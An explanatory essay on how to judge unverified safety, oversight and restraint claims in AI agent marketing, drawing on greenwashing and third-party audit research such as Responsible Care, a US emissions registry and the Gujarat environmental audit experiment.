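# Detecting unverified safety and responsibility claims in AI agent marketing

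## What vendors claim and what it means for a claim to be unverified

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, such as sending emails, changing records or making payments. Software companies and AI laboratories sell agents to businesses, which use them in customer service, IT support, human resources and finance. These vendors claim that their agents have guardrails (technical measures meant to stop an agent from producing or doing something harmful), that people stay in charge, and that the agents do no more than they should. Such a safety claim may be true, but it is unverified if no evidence is available that an outsider could check.

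Environmental marketing raised much the same problem decades earlier. Companies described their products and factories as clean, and buyers had no way to verify it. Researchers began to measure how much these descriptions differed from practice and which checks made them more accurate. How much of that research applies to AI agents depends on how similar the two kinds of claims are.

### An agent and the parties around it

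According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent differs from a chatbot because it works in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. For example, an agent reads the receipts from a business trip and files them in the company's system, which flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it might stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again.

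Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach). A well-trained model is still open to attack if the harness is badly configured or a tool is too permissive. An agent's safety therefore depends on all four parts, which usually come from several companies.

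The model developer trains the model. The vendor sells the agent, or a platform for building agents. Sometimes one firm does both, but often the two are separate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 prominent agents it catalogued relied on just three families of models. The deployer is the business that buys, configures and uses the agent. The agent's actions also affect other people, such as the deployer's customers, who may never have heard of the vendor.

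This division complicates even simple promises. Salesforce, which sells the agent product Agentforce, says that its software "ensures zero data retention by third-party LLMs" (large language models, the kind of model these agents run on). That is a promise about what other companies do with data. In the same article, Salesforce describes permissions, auditing and encryption as features the customer controls and recommends further security products for closer monitoring and automatic blocking, so two businesses that buy the same agent could have quite different protection.

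A fictional case will help to keep the parties apart. A vendor sells an agent that handles customer refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, compares the request with the refund policy, and either pays or passes the case to an employee. It runs on a model that the vendor licenses from an AI laboratory. An online furniture retailer buys the agent, connects it to its order records and payment system, and sets a rule that an employee must approve any refund above $200. The vendor's website makes four claims:

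- The agent's guardrails block unsafe actions.
- A human is always in control.
- The agent acts only within its permissions.
- The company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

The refund agent might pay a fraudster, refuse a valid refund claim, or send one customer another customer's address. Microsoft (2026) lists "data oversharing, tool misuse, or over-privileged actions" among the dangers of agents in general, and distinguishes agents that use a user's access from agents with their own credentials. The refund agent has its own credentials, so only the permissions that the vendor and the retailer have given it limit what it can reach.

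### Guardrails, oversight and restraint

The refund vendor's first three claims are examples of the guardrail, human oversight and restraint claims that real vendors make. Human oversight means that a person can approve, watch, correct or stop what an agent does. In a restraint claim, a vendor says that it or its agent will not do something. A laboratory's promise not to release an unsafe model is one example, but on product pages these claims are mostly about access to data.

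Four large vendors make all three kinds of claim. The wording below comes from Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI*; Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work*, which advertises its agent management product, Agent 365; ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower*, which advertises a rival product, and a ServiceNow security article; and OpenAI's sales page for its agent platform, Frontier, and the platform's launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

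| Vendor | Guardrails | Human oversight | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Safety rules "remain in place even if a user tries to override them" | "Users can pause, edit, or override actions at any time" | "Agents only retrieve data that a user is authorized to access" |
| Microsoft | "IT-defined guardrails" for agents and the people who manage them | Administrators have "a comprehensive view of all agents in their organization" | Agent 365 "enforces least privilege access" (no more access than the work needs) |
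| ServiceNow | "Block prompt injections" (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads) | "Flip a kill switch to stop an AI agent" | ServiceNow confines agents to what they are "designed to handle—nothing more" |
| OpenAI | OpenAI gives each agent "explicit permissions and guardrails" | "Agent actions are visible and auditable" | Agents act "without over-permissioning or added risk" |

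These phrases commit the vendors to very different things. A buyer could test a kill switch during a trial by checking whether it stops the agent. ServiceNow's claim that its inventory of a customer's AI systems has "no blind spots" is much harder to establish, because someone would have to show that the inventory had missed no agent in the business. Microsoft writes that with its product "every agent starts secure, governed, and compliant", but adds further down that agents built outside certain Microsoft channels need additional steps before they appear in the inventory, so "every agent" means only those already in the inventory.

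The word "guardrail" is looser still. Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* defines the company's guardrails as "a set of rules, guidelines, and best practices". Salesforce also counts system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model's role and limits, among its platform guardrails. An instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a permission check in the payment software blocks a payment whatever the model produces. The furniture retailer needs to know which of these it is buying, because only the permission check would prevent a $5,000 refund without approval if the model ignored its instructions.

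Claims about human oversight tend to describe how users can control an agent, but not whether they do so in practice. Users may well be able to pause an agent at any time, but this only helps if someone is watching, and Anthropic acknowledges that people who get repeated approval requests sometimes stop paying attention to them.

### Four states of a claim

Suppose the retailer reads that the refund agent's guardrails block unsafe actions, but finds no evidence for it. The claim could be in any of four states.

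It could be false. Perhaps a filter screens the messages that the agent writes to customers, while nothing at all screens the payments.

A vendor's claim could mislead by omission. For example, a vendor might know that its filter works on requests in English but often fails on requests in Spanish, and mention only the English results on its website.

A vendor's own evidence might not support its safety claim. For example, the vendor may never have tested its guardrails, or may have tested them last year on a version of the agent that used a different model. The guardrails might work well, but the vendor has no grounds for saying so. It lacks what is usually called substantiation, which is evidence that a company holds for a claim when it makes the claim.

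An unverified claim may be true but impossible for outsiders to check. For example, a vendor may have attacked its own agent thousands of times and fixed what it found, but kept the results private.

The states can overlap (a false claim will often be unsupported too), and they look identical to someone who has only the website to go on, but they call for different remedies. A vendor has to correct or withdraw a false claim, and add the missing facts to one that misleads by omission. An unsupported claim needs testing, though if good tests already exist, the vendor need only publish them or let somebody independent look at them. A missing test report therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, and a journalist who wants to call a vendor's claim false needs evidence about the agent itself.

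Some vendors are fairly open about the state of the evidence. Anthropic writes that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, that companies test their own systems by their own methods, and that "none are independently verified". It also says that its layers of defence "are not a guarantee". Such caveats make a claim less likely to mislead by omission, but they don't make it easier to check.

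### Why use does not reveal safety

Buyers learn about most products by looking at them or using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality they learn after opening it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example, because a customer still doesn't know afterwards whether the car needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts its survey of credence goods markets from this worry.

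An agent is partly an experience good, meaning that buyers learn some of its qualities by using it. A retailer will know within a week whether its refund agent is quick and polite. Safety is harder to judge this way because the failures that matter are rare. If the agent wrongly pays one refund in 10,000, a retailer that watches a trial of 200 refunds has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it happen. Even 3,000 refunds without a mistake rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above roughly one in 1,000. These figures also assume that mistakes fall at random, whereas fraudsters search for a request that works and then repeat it. Until a fraudster turns up, an agent with good guardrails will behave the same as one with none. Other failures don't affect the result at all, as when an agent reads more customer records than it needs but still produces a correct refund.

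*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of AI system attributes that are hard for outsiders to check. Outsiders can detect "credence" attributes, such as fairness and safety against rare threats, only as trends over many observations. They cannot detect "Potemkin" attributes, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release, without inside information. An organised third party could collect enough observations to check a credence attribute, but checking a Potemkin attribute requires access to the company or its files.

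The refund vendor's claims fall across this range. The retailer can ask to see the certificate and can inspect most of the permissions, many of which it set itself. Whether the guardrails hold against a determined attacker is a credence attribute, and whether the vendor ever tried to find out is a Potemkin attribute. Journalists and the retailer's customers have no access to logs or settings, so they can judge less of this than the retailer can.

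Environmental claims have the same structure. A buyer can't tell from using a sofa how much carbon its manufacture released or what the factory did with its solvents. The seller knows these facts or could find them out, but the buyer pays on the basis of a description.

### Greenwashing and its AI relatives

Greenwashing is communication that makes a company's environmental record look better than it is. Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, in *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, cite Volkswagen, which advertised its diesel cars as eco-friendly although it had programmed them to detect emissions tests and alter the results. Few cases are so blatant, and many researchers concentrate on selective disclosure, where a company publishes favourable results and withholds unfavourable ones, or on "decoupling", where what a company says differs from what it does. Much of their data comes from ESG disclosure,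 a company's reporting on its environmental, social and governance record.

Scholars disagree on whether greenwashing requires intent. Bernini, Giuliani and La Rosa (2023), in *Measuring greenwashing*, report that one influential synthesis of earlier definitions included "a deliberate strategy" in the core of its definition, while other researchers recognise unintentional greenwashing, which can begin outside management, for instance in the supply chain. Under another view, greenwashing exists only once somebody has accused the company of it. The measurements can't settle the question. Of the 111 studies that Lublóy and colleagues reviewed, only nine assessed actual incidents. Most of the rest computed a gap between a company's disclosures and a score of its performance, which doesn't show what anyone intended.

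AI agent vendors can also mislead customers unintentionally. For example, if the laboratory behind the refund agent updates its model, a filter may stop working while the vendor's marketing department leaves last year's claim on the website. The retailer would lose as much money as if the vendor had lied.

AI has its own "washing" terms, most of them about capability. AI washing means overstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. Agent washing is the same for agents. In *Agent Washing*, the lawyers Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel apply the term to companies that call ordinary automation "agentic", exaggerate how autonomous and reliable an agent is, or play down its risks and gaps in its controls. This last practice overlaps with safety washing, which means presenting a product or company as safer than the available evidence shows. The three lawyers expect the legal theories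 from AI-washing cases to extend to agent washing. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, defines AI washing more broadly, to include an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

In AI research, "safety washing" had a narrower meaning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) used the term for organisations misrepresenting advances in AI capability as improvements in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) attributed the practice partly to public relations, with companies trying to look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with general capability. Both papers address the problem in research, but buyers of agents encounter it in sales copy, where a safety claim may come with no score.

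Agent washing and safety washing can conflict, because agent washing exaggerates the agent's independence and safety washing may exaggerate people's control over it. ServiceNow's *Put AI Agents to work for you* defines an agent as something that can act "without continuous human intervention" and describes the company's own agents as "secured and governed". Both can be true if someone has decided which actions need a person's approval. Chandrasekhar and colleagues advise companies not to market an agent as autonomous if it needs approval before it contacts anyone outside the company. Conversely, if the refund vendor also advertises that its agent clears the overnight queue with no staff on shift, then no human is in control of those refunds.

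## Why voluntary responsibility claims diverge from practice

Companies can mislead buyers without writing anything false. Some publish their good results and withhold the bad ones, which is selective disclosure. Others join a code of conduct or publish a policy without changing their practices, which researchers call symbolic adoption. Environmental researchers have measured both, often by comparing companies' voluntary claims with figures they were legally required to file.

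### What silence tells a buyer

In the early 2000s, the cruise line Royal Caribbean cited its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of environmental progress. Only 3 of its 26 ships had the systems, and those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) use this case in *Greenwash* to support their definition of greenwashing as selective disclosure.

In theory, sceptical buyers can defeat this tactic. Suppose ten vendors test how well their agents resist attack, their scores run from 1 to 10 with no ties, and buyers know that all ten have tested. The vendor with a 10 publishes its score. Buyers now expect the other nine to average 5, so every vendor with a score above 5 gains by publishing too. That lowers the expected average of those still silent, so more vendors publish, until only the vendor with a 1 has nothing to gain. Buyers can then infer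 that vendor's score from its silence. Lyon and Maxwell trace this result to earlier economic theory, in which buyers who assume the worst of a silent firm can force full disclosure. The result holds only if publishing costs nothing and buyers know that the firm has the information.

Buyers of AI agents often don't know whether a vendor has tested its agents. If 60 of 100 vendors test their agents, half of all the agents would fail the test, and vendors publish only passes, then buyers can't tell whether a vendor with no published result failed the test or never ran it.

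| | Agent would pass | Agent would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor tests (60) | 30, all published | 30, all silent |
| Vendor doesn't test (40) | 20, all silent | 20, all silent |

Of the 70 agents whose vendors are silent, 50 would fail. An agent from a silent vendor is therefore more likely to fail than the average agent (71 per cent against 50 per cent), but a buyer who rejected every silent vendor would also turn away 20 sound agents.

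More generally, if a share *t* of vendors test and a share *f* of agents would fail, the failure rate among silent vendors is *f* / (1 − *t*(1 − *f*)). If half of all agents would fail, that rate is 56 per cent when a fifth of vendors test, 91 per cent when nine-tenths do and 100 per cent when they all do. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of failure when testing is more common. The formula assumes that the decision to test does not depend on the agent's quality. If vendors with weak agents avoid testing, the failure rate among silent vendors is higher than these figures.

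Vendors whose agents failed tests profit when buyers can't tell them from vendors that haven't tested. If buyers would pay $100,000 for an agent that passes and nothing for one that fails, they would pay about $29,000 for one from a vendor that discloses no results. A vendor that knows its agent failed can get that $29,000 by staying silent, at the expense of untested vendors whose agents are sound. Buyers can't separate the two groups by asking whether they have tested, because a vendor whose agent failed can say it hasn't tested yet. A vendor can prove that it ran a test by producing the report, but it is very hard to prove that no test took place.

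### How penalties can produce silence

Campaigners try to make selective disclosure costly by exposing it. Lyon and Maxwell built a model to work out how companies would respond.

In the model, a company has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not know each outcome when the company reports. The manager can withhold an outcome but can't lie about it, because outsiders can verify whatever the company publishes. Investors value the company based on what it publishes and what they infer from its omissions. If the company reports a success and says nothing about its other activity, an activist investigates, and sometimes finds and punishes a hidden failure.

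A manager who knows only of successes will publish them, and one who knows only of failures will publish nothing. Penalties matter when the manager knows of one success and one failure, and can publish both, only the success (which is greenwashing), or nothing.

Suppose a company has two activities, each worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the manager has a 50 per cent chance of learning each outcome before reporting. One activity succeeds, the other fails, and the manager learns both outcomes. If the company publishes both, investors value it at 1. If it publishes only the success and isn't punished for it, they value it at about 1.67, because they think the manager probably hasn't learned the other outcome yet.

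If the expected penalty for greenwashing (the chance that the activist succeeds, multiplied by the damage to the company) is also 1, greenwashing is no longer profitable. The company instead publishes nothing, because investors value a silent company of this kind at about 1.27, which is more than it would get for publishing both results.

With a penalty this large, the company publishes everything if its probability of success is below 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the probability that the manager knows an outcome, and hides a mixed record if it is above. When managers learn half of all outcomes, the threshold is 67 per cent. When they learn 90 per cent, it is 91 per cent, and the company in the example would publish its failure.

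Greenwashing persists under lighter penalties among companies with middling prospects. A company that everyone expects to do badly discloses both successes and failures, because it gains a lot from announcing a success and loses little by admitting a failure. A company with an excellent reputation says nothing, since one more success would help it little and a failure could hurt it badly. Raising the penalty always reduces greenwashing in the model, but it makes some of the better companies "clam up".

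Lyon and Maxwell assume that once a company has an environmental management system, the procedures by which it tracks its own impact, its manager can no longer plausibly plead ignorance. They don't assume that the system makes the company any cleaner. As investors become surer that the manager knows the results, they grow more suspicious of silence, and companies with mixed records move towards full disclosure. A manager may therefore prefer not to have the system. Lyon and Maxwell cite evidence that many US firms avoided ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. An agent vendor has a similar reason not to commission a demanding test, since if its agent failed, the vendor would have a bad result to hide.

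Some evidence fits the model's prediction that companies write more when scrutiny of a risky industry rises. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space that their annual reports gave to environmental issues, and the increase was not limited to Exxon. However, a page count doesn't show whether the extra pages were accurate. The model also assumes that managers cannot lie, which is too generous for agent marketing because a product page can promise things that no outsider can verify.

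### Reported cuts and rising emissions

The US Department of Energy used to run a voluntary registry in which companies reported how much they had cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the cuts that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas emissions from utilities that did not participate fell.

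Actual emissions could be calculated because utilities also had to file detailed fuel-use data with a federal regulator. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a press release about an earlier version of the study, 323 of 550 reports to the registry (59 per cent) coincided with a real increase in emissions.

The rules allowed most of this. A utility could report on a single project instead of the whole company, so one that saved 100,000 tonnes at one power station and added 300,000 at another could report a cut of 100,000. It could also choose as its baseline any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical figure for what it would otherwise have emitted. "The problem is not that companies are lying," Lyon said in the release, blaming lax and inconsistent rules instead. The department began to require companywide figures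 in 2006, though the researchers thought only mandatory reporting to a consistent standard would solve the problem.

Kim and Lyon found that taking part in the registry had no significant effect on how a utility's carbon intensity changed. Participants tended to be large and, according to the 2007 release, faced growing demand, so part of the rise in their emissions probably came from selling more electricity. But a reader of the registry would have thought they were cutting their emissions. An agent vendor could create a similarly favorable impression by announcing that its filter blocked 40,000 attacks last month, without saying how many got through.

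Reporting for a whole company doesn't remove the problem if companies can choose their own methods. For example, institutional investors use the Carbon Disclosure Project to press companies to reveal their emissions. *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms* (Stanny, 2013) found that many large US companies answered the project's questionnaire but left out how much they emitted or how they had calculated it. *Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP* (Stanny, 2018) compared the emissions that the largest US utilities reported to the project with mandatory figures, and found that the mandatory figures, which should have been smaller, were larger for some utilities. The companies had drawn different boundaries around their operations and used different accounting methods, so a low figure was not necessarily an attempt to deceive.

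### Which companies disclose selectively

The registry covered one industry in one country. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) covers 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. It compares how much each company discloses with how much of the disclosed information matters. The three researchers explain in LSE Business Review that a company discloses selectively when it publishes many relatively inconsequential indicators but not the more consequential ones. A mining company would do this if it reported its office electricity, paper use and business travel but not the toxic waste from its mines.

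In a draft of the paper, Marquis and Toffel set out two opposing predictions. Companies with poor records have more to hide, so they might disclose more selectively. But regulators, campaigners and journalists also watch them more closely, which makes selective disclosure riskier. The second effect was stronger. Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively than cleaner ones. The difference was especially large in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties, and among companies listed on a foreign stock exchange.

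This agrees with Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which companies with poor prospects are the most willing to disclose in full. However, the data are observational, and countries with many environmental groups differ from others in ways that cannot all be controlled for. Greenwashing has also persisted despite growing attention to it. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*, Lyon describes an "explosion" of new greenwashing in the early 2020s, which surprised him because a decade earlier he had expected a decline.

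The finding gives buyers of agents a reason not to trust a vendor merely because it has had no scandals. A small vendor that nobody scrutinises can report whichever indicators it prefers. Applying the measure to agents would also require some agreement on which indicators matter. For the refund agent, these would surely include the rate of wrong payments and the share of attacks that succeed, but not the number of guardrails.

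### Joining a code without changing

Responsible Care is the best-studied case of possible symbolic adoption. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted the programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

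The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

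King and Lenox asked whether a programme like this could work anyway. Executives might shame laggards at meetings, new values might spread through member companies, and the better companies might teach the worse ones how to cut pollution. Or companies might take the good publicity and do nothing.

King and Lenox's data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. US facilities above a certain size had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government, and King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions of a facility of a given size in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored every facility by how far it was above or below that level.

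Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This stricter method estimates the effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster than other companies.

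Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members' slower improvement doesn't mean that their pollution was rising. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join the programme. If those that find it hard to cut pollution are the keenest to join, members will look bad even if the programme helps them. But a company joins with all its plants at once. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it wouldn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran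 and Finger therefore used the conditions around a company's other plants, along with its earlier membership of the trade association, to help estimate the effect of joining.

In their main estimate, members' air pollution intensity (toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee) was about 5 per cent higher than that of comparable plants. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher, so membership may have made no difference, but a large reduction is very unlikely. In several specifications that let the effect vary over time, members' intensity was 7–9 per cent higher, though these results were significant only at the 10 per cent level. For comparison, the average plant's intensity fell by 6 per cent a year. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger enlarged the panel to 3,278 plants, their estimate of the average increase in pollution intensity rose to about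 15 per cent.

Both studies looked at pollution, which only one of the programme's six codes covered. Because Bhopal was an accident, members may have worked harder on preventing accidents than on reducing pollution. The results also describe the programme before 2002, when it began to require third-party certification.

The UN Global Compact, under which companies commit to a set of UN principles, has attracted similar suspicion. Lyon and Maxwell quote the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who complained in 2000 that companies could sign it and "bluewash" themselves, blue being the UN's colour. Marquis and Toffel mention later accusations that some participants used the UN's name to distract from questionable practices. These accusations are much weaker evidence than the studies of Responsible Care because they involve no comparison between participants and similar companies that never signed.

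### Why weak programmes attract poor performers

A programme without checks can end up with worse members than the industry as a whole, even if its founders are sincere. Suppose a safety label for AI agents brings a vendor with a bad reputation $300,000 a year in extra sales, and a vendor with a good reputation $200,000. Meeting the standard would cost the bad vendor $500,000, because it has so much to fix, and the good vendor $50,000.

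If someone checks whether vendors do the work, only the good vendor joins. Without checks, the label costs only the membership fee, say $20,000, so both vendors join. The bad vendor gains $280,000 a year, compared with $130,000 for a good vendor that does the work. The good vendor will also notice that it could save $50,000 by skipping the work.

Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. King and Lenox add that membership can act as insurance, because after an accident a company can point to the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. This protection is most valuable to the companies most likely to have accidents. Membership also makes companies look alike, so it is harder for outsiders to tell which ones deserve pressure.

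King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care was deteriorating because poor performers were joining and good ones were leaving to protect their names. The programme attracted dirtier companies from the start, but companies that joined or left after 1990 were much like the existing members. The large, famous companies had a reason to stay whatever the others did, since the whole industry's reputation affected theirs.

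Poor performers may also have a legitimate reason to join, since they have the most to learn. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found some support for this. The programme's effect was less harmful at plants that had polluted more the year before, perhaps because those plants learned better practices from other members. But they could attribute a significant reduction in pollution intensity to the programme at only about 1 per cent of participating plants.

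### When disclosure tracks performance

Not all voluntary disclosure is misleading. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2008 study by Clarkson and colleagues in which companies with lower toxic emissions relative to sales disclosed more environmental information. Earlier work by Patten had found that companies with worse records disclosed more.

Lyon and Maxwell argue that both could be right. Cleaner companies more often have only good news, which they publish, but when their record is mixed they are more likely than dirtier companies to stay silent. With the heavy penalty described earlier and managers who learn half of all outcomes, a company with a 65 per cent success rate publishes 0.76 results on average. At 70 per cent that falls to 0.60, because the company now hides mixed records, and at 95 per cent it rises to 0.93. More disclosure could go with a better or a worse record, depending on which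 companies a researcher samples. How much an agent vendor publishes about safety is therefore a poor guide to how safe its agent is.

Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, find support for the idea that what poor performers disclose depends on whether the information is financially material, meaning important to investors' decisions. They also question the view that these companies simply advertise the good and hide the bad, noting recent evidence against it.

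Some companies understate their achievements. *Research on Greenwashing*, a guide by greenwashing researchers to their own papers, calls this deliberate modesty in ESG disclosure "brownwashing". A company might do it because its investors regard environmental spending as a waste of money. Others fear that boasting will attract attacks. Lyon and Maxwell contrast the oil company BP, which often talked about fighting global warming and was denounced at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, with Exxon, which was openly sceptical about climate change and drew less attention from activists.

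AI vendors might have similar motives. If a vendor publishes a detailed account of how attackers beat its agent, rivals' sales staff can quote it, even if their own company has a worse agent and publishes less about safety. Some of the vendors that say least about safety could therefore have done good work, which is another reason not to treat silence as proof of a bad product.

### Conditions that predict divergence

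Together, these studies suggest five conditions under which a voluntary claim is more likely to differ from practice. A buyer can use them to decide where to look more closely, but can't add them up into a score because none of the studies has weighed all five against one another.

Vague wording is the easiest to spot. In 2009 TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, examined 2,219 products with green claims and judged that 98 per cent committed at least one of its "sins of greenwashing". These sins include vagueness and missing proof as well as outright falsehood, so the figure is less damning than it sounds. But vagueness protects the seller, because if the refund vendor never says which actions count as "unsafe", no payment its agent makes can prove the claim wrong.

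A claim is also riskier to trust when nobody has measured an outcome. Responsible Care asked members to adopt practices, and the energy registry let participants choose their own measure. King and Lenox could compare promises with results only because US law required chemical plants to report their releases, and they thought such a study would be "almost impossible" in many other industries. A similar study of AI agents would need comparable records of what the agents did and how often they failed.

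The lack of sanctions matters because a company can join a voluntary program cheaply and avoid the expense of complying. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with US nuclear power, where the industry's own safety institute could turn to a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power also had fewer companies and less economic competition, so sanctions may not explain all of its success.

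Buyers can't easily tell from a website whether a company faces little scrutiny. A useful sign is whether anyone outside the company could expose a false claim and would have a reason to try. Thousands of people may attack a famous laboratory's model in the week of its release, while an agent built on that model for one industry may have no critics.

Finally, a valuable label tempts companies to claim it early. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* reports that greenwashing was more common among companies that were expanding or that needed a regulator's consent for something new. "Companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely," Lyon says. The closest watcher of a young agent vendor may well be a large customer's security team, which won't approve a purchase until someone has ticked the box for guardrails.

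The refund vendor's claims differ on these conditions even though they appear on the same page. "The agent acts only within its permissions" is fairly specific, and the furniture retailer can check it against the permissions it set and the payments that followed. "The agent's guardrails block unsafe actions" is vague and comes with no failure rate, and the vendor faces no penalty if it is wrong unless the contract includes one. The retailer should spend most of its checking time on the guardrails.

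## Third-party audits and who pays for them

The furniture retailer could try a few attacks on the refund agent's guardrails, but it probably lacks the staff to test them thoroughly, so it may look for a report by an outside auditor. The vendor would normally choose and pay that auditor, so the auditor's income would depend on the company whose claims it was checking.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write that the audited party hires the auditor in every audit market they know of. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and other companies may hear that the auditor is strict. Clients can also shop around, so auditors have a reason to compete on leniency as well as price. These incentives can distort audit reports even when nobody pays a bribe.

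### The old market in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its air and water pollution, and filed a report with the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports. It could also close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, and about a tenth of the plants in the study had lost a utility connection this way in the year before it began.

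Yet the plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them only briefly. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator didn't follow them up.

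### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reformed system in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of the 473 eligible plants, most of which were textile factories, they randomly assigned 233 to the reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
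| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second measurement of 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus scheme in the second year |

The second measurements are called back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but not which plants would get one. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

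Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning their auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Only 19 per cent of the back-checks were in that range. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, compared with 59 per cent in the back-checks.

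The clustering alone would not have proved that auditors were making up numbers, because plants might have aimed for just under the limit to save money on pollution control, or the regulator might have chosen a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. But then the back-checks would have clustered there too, and they did not. Auditors even overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

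Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent, but didn't end the practice. For suspended particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings at reformed plants were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-checks.

Audit firms that worked in both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second) were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. Because this compares each firm with itself, more honest auditors joining the reformed system would not fully explain the difference.

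About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30. The estimate depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

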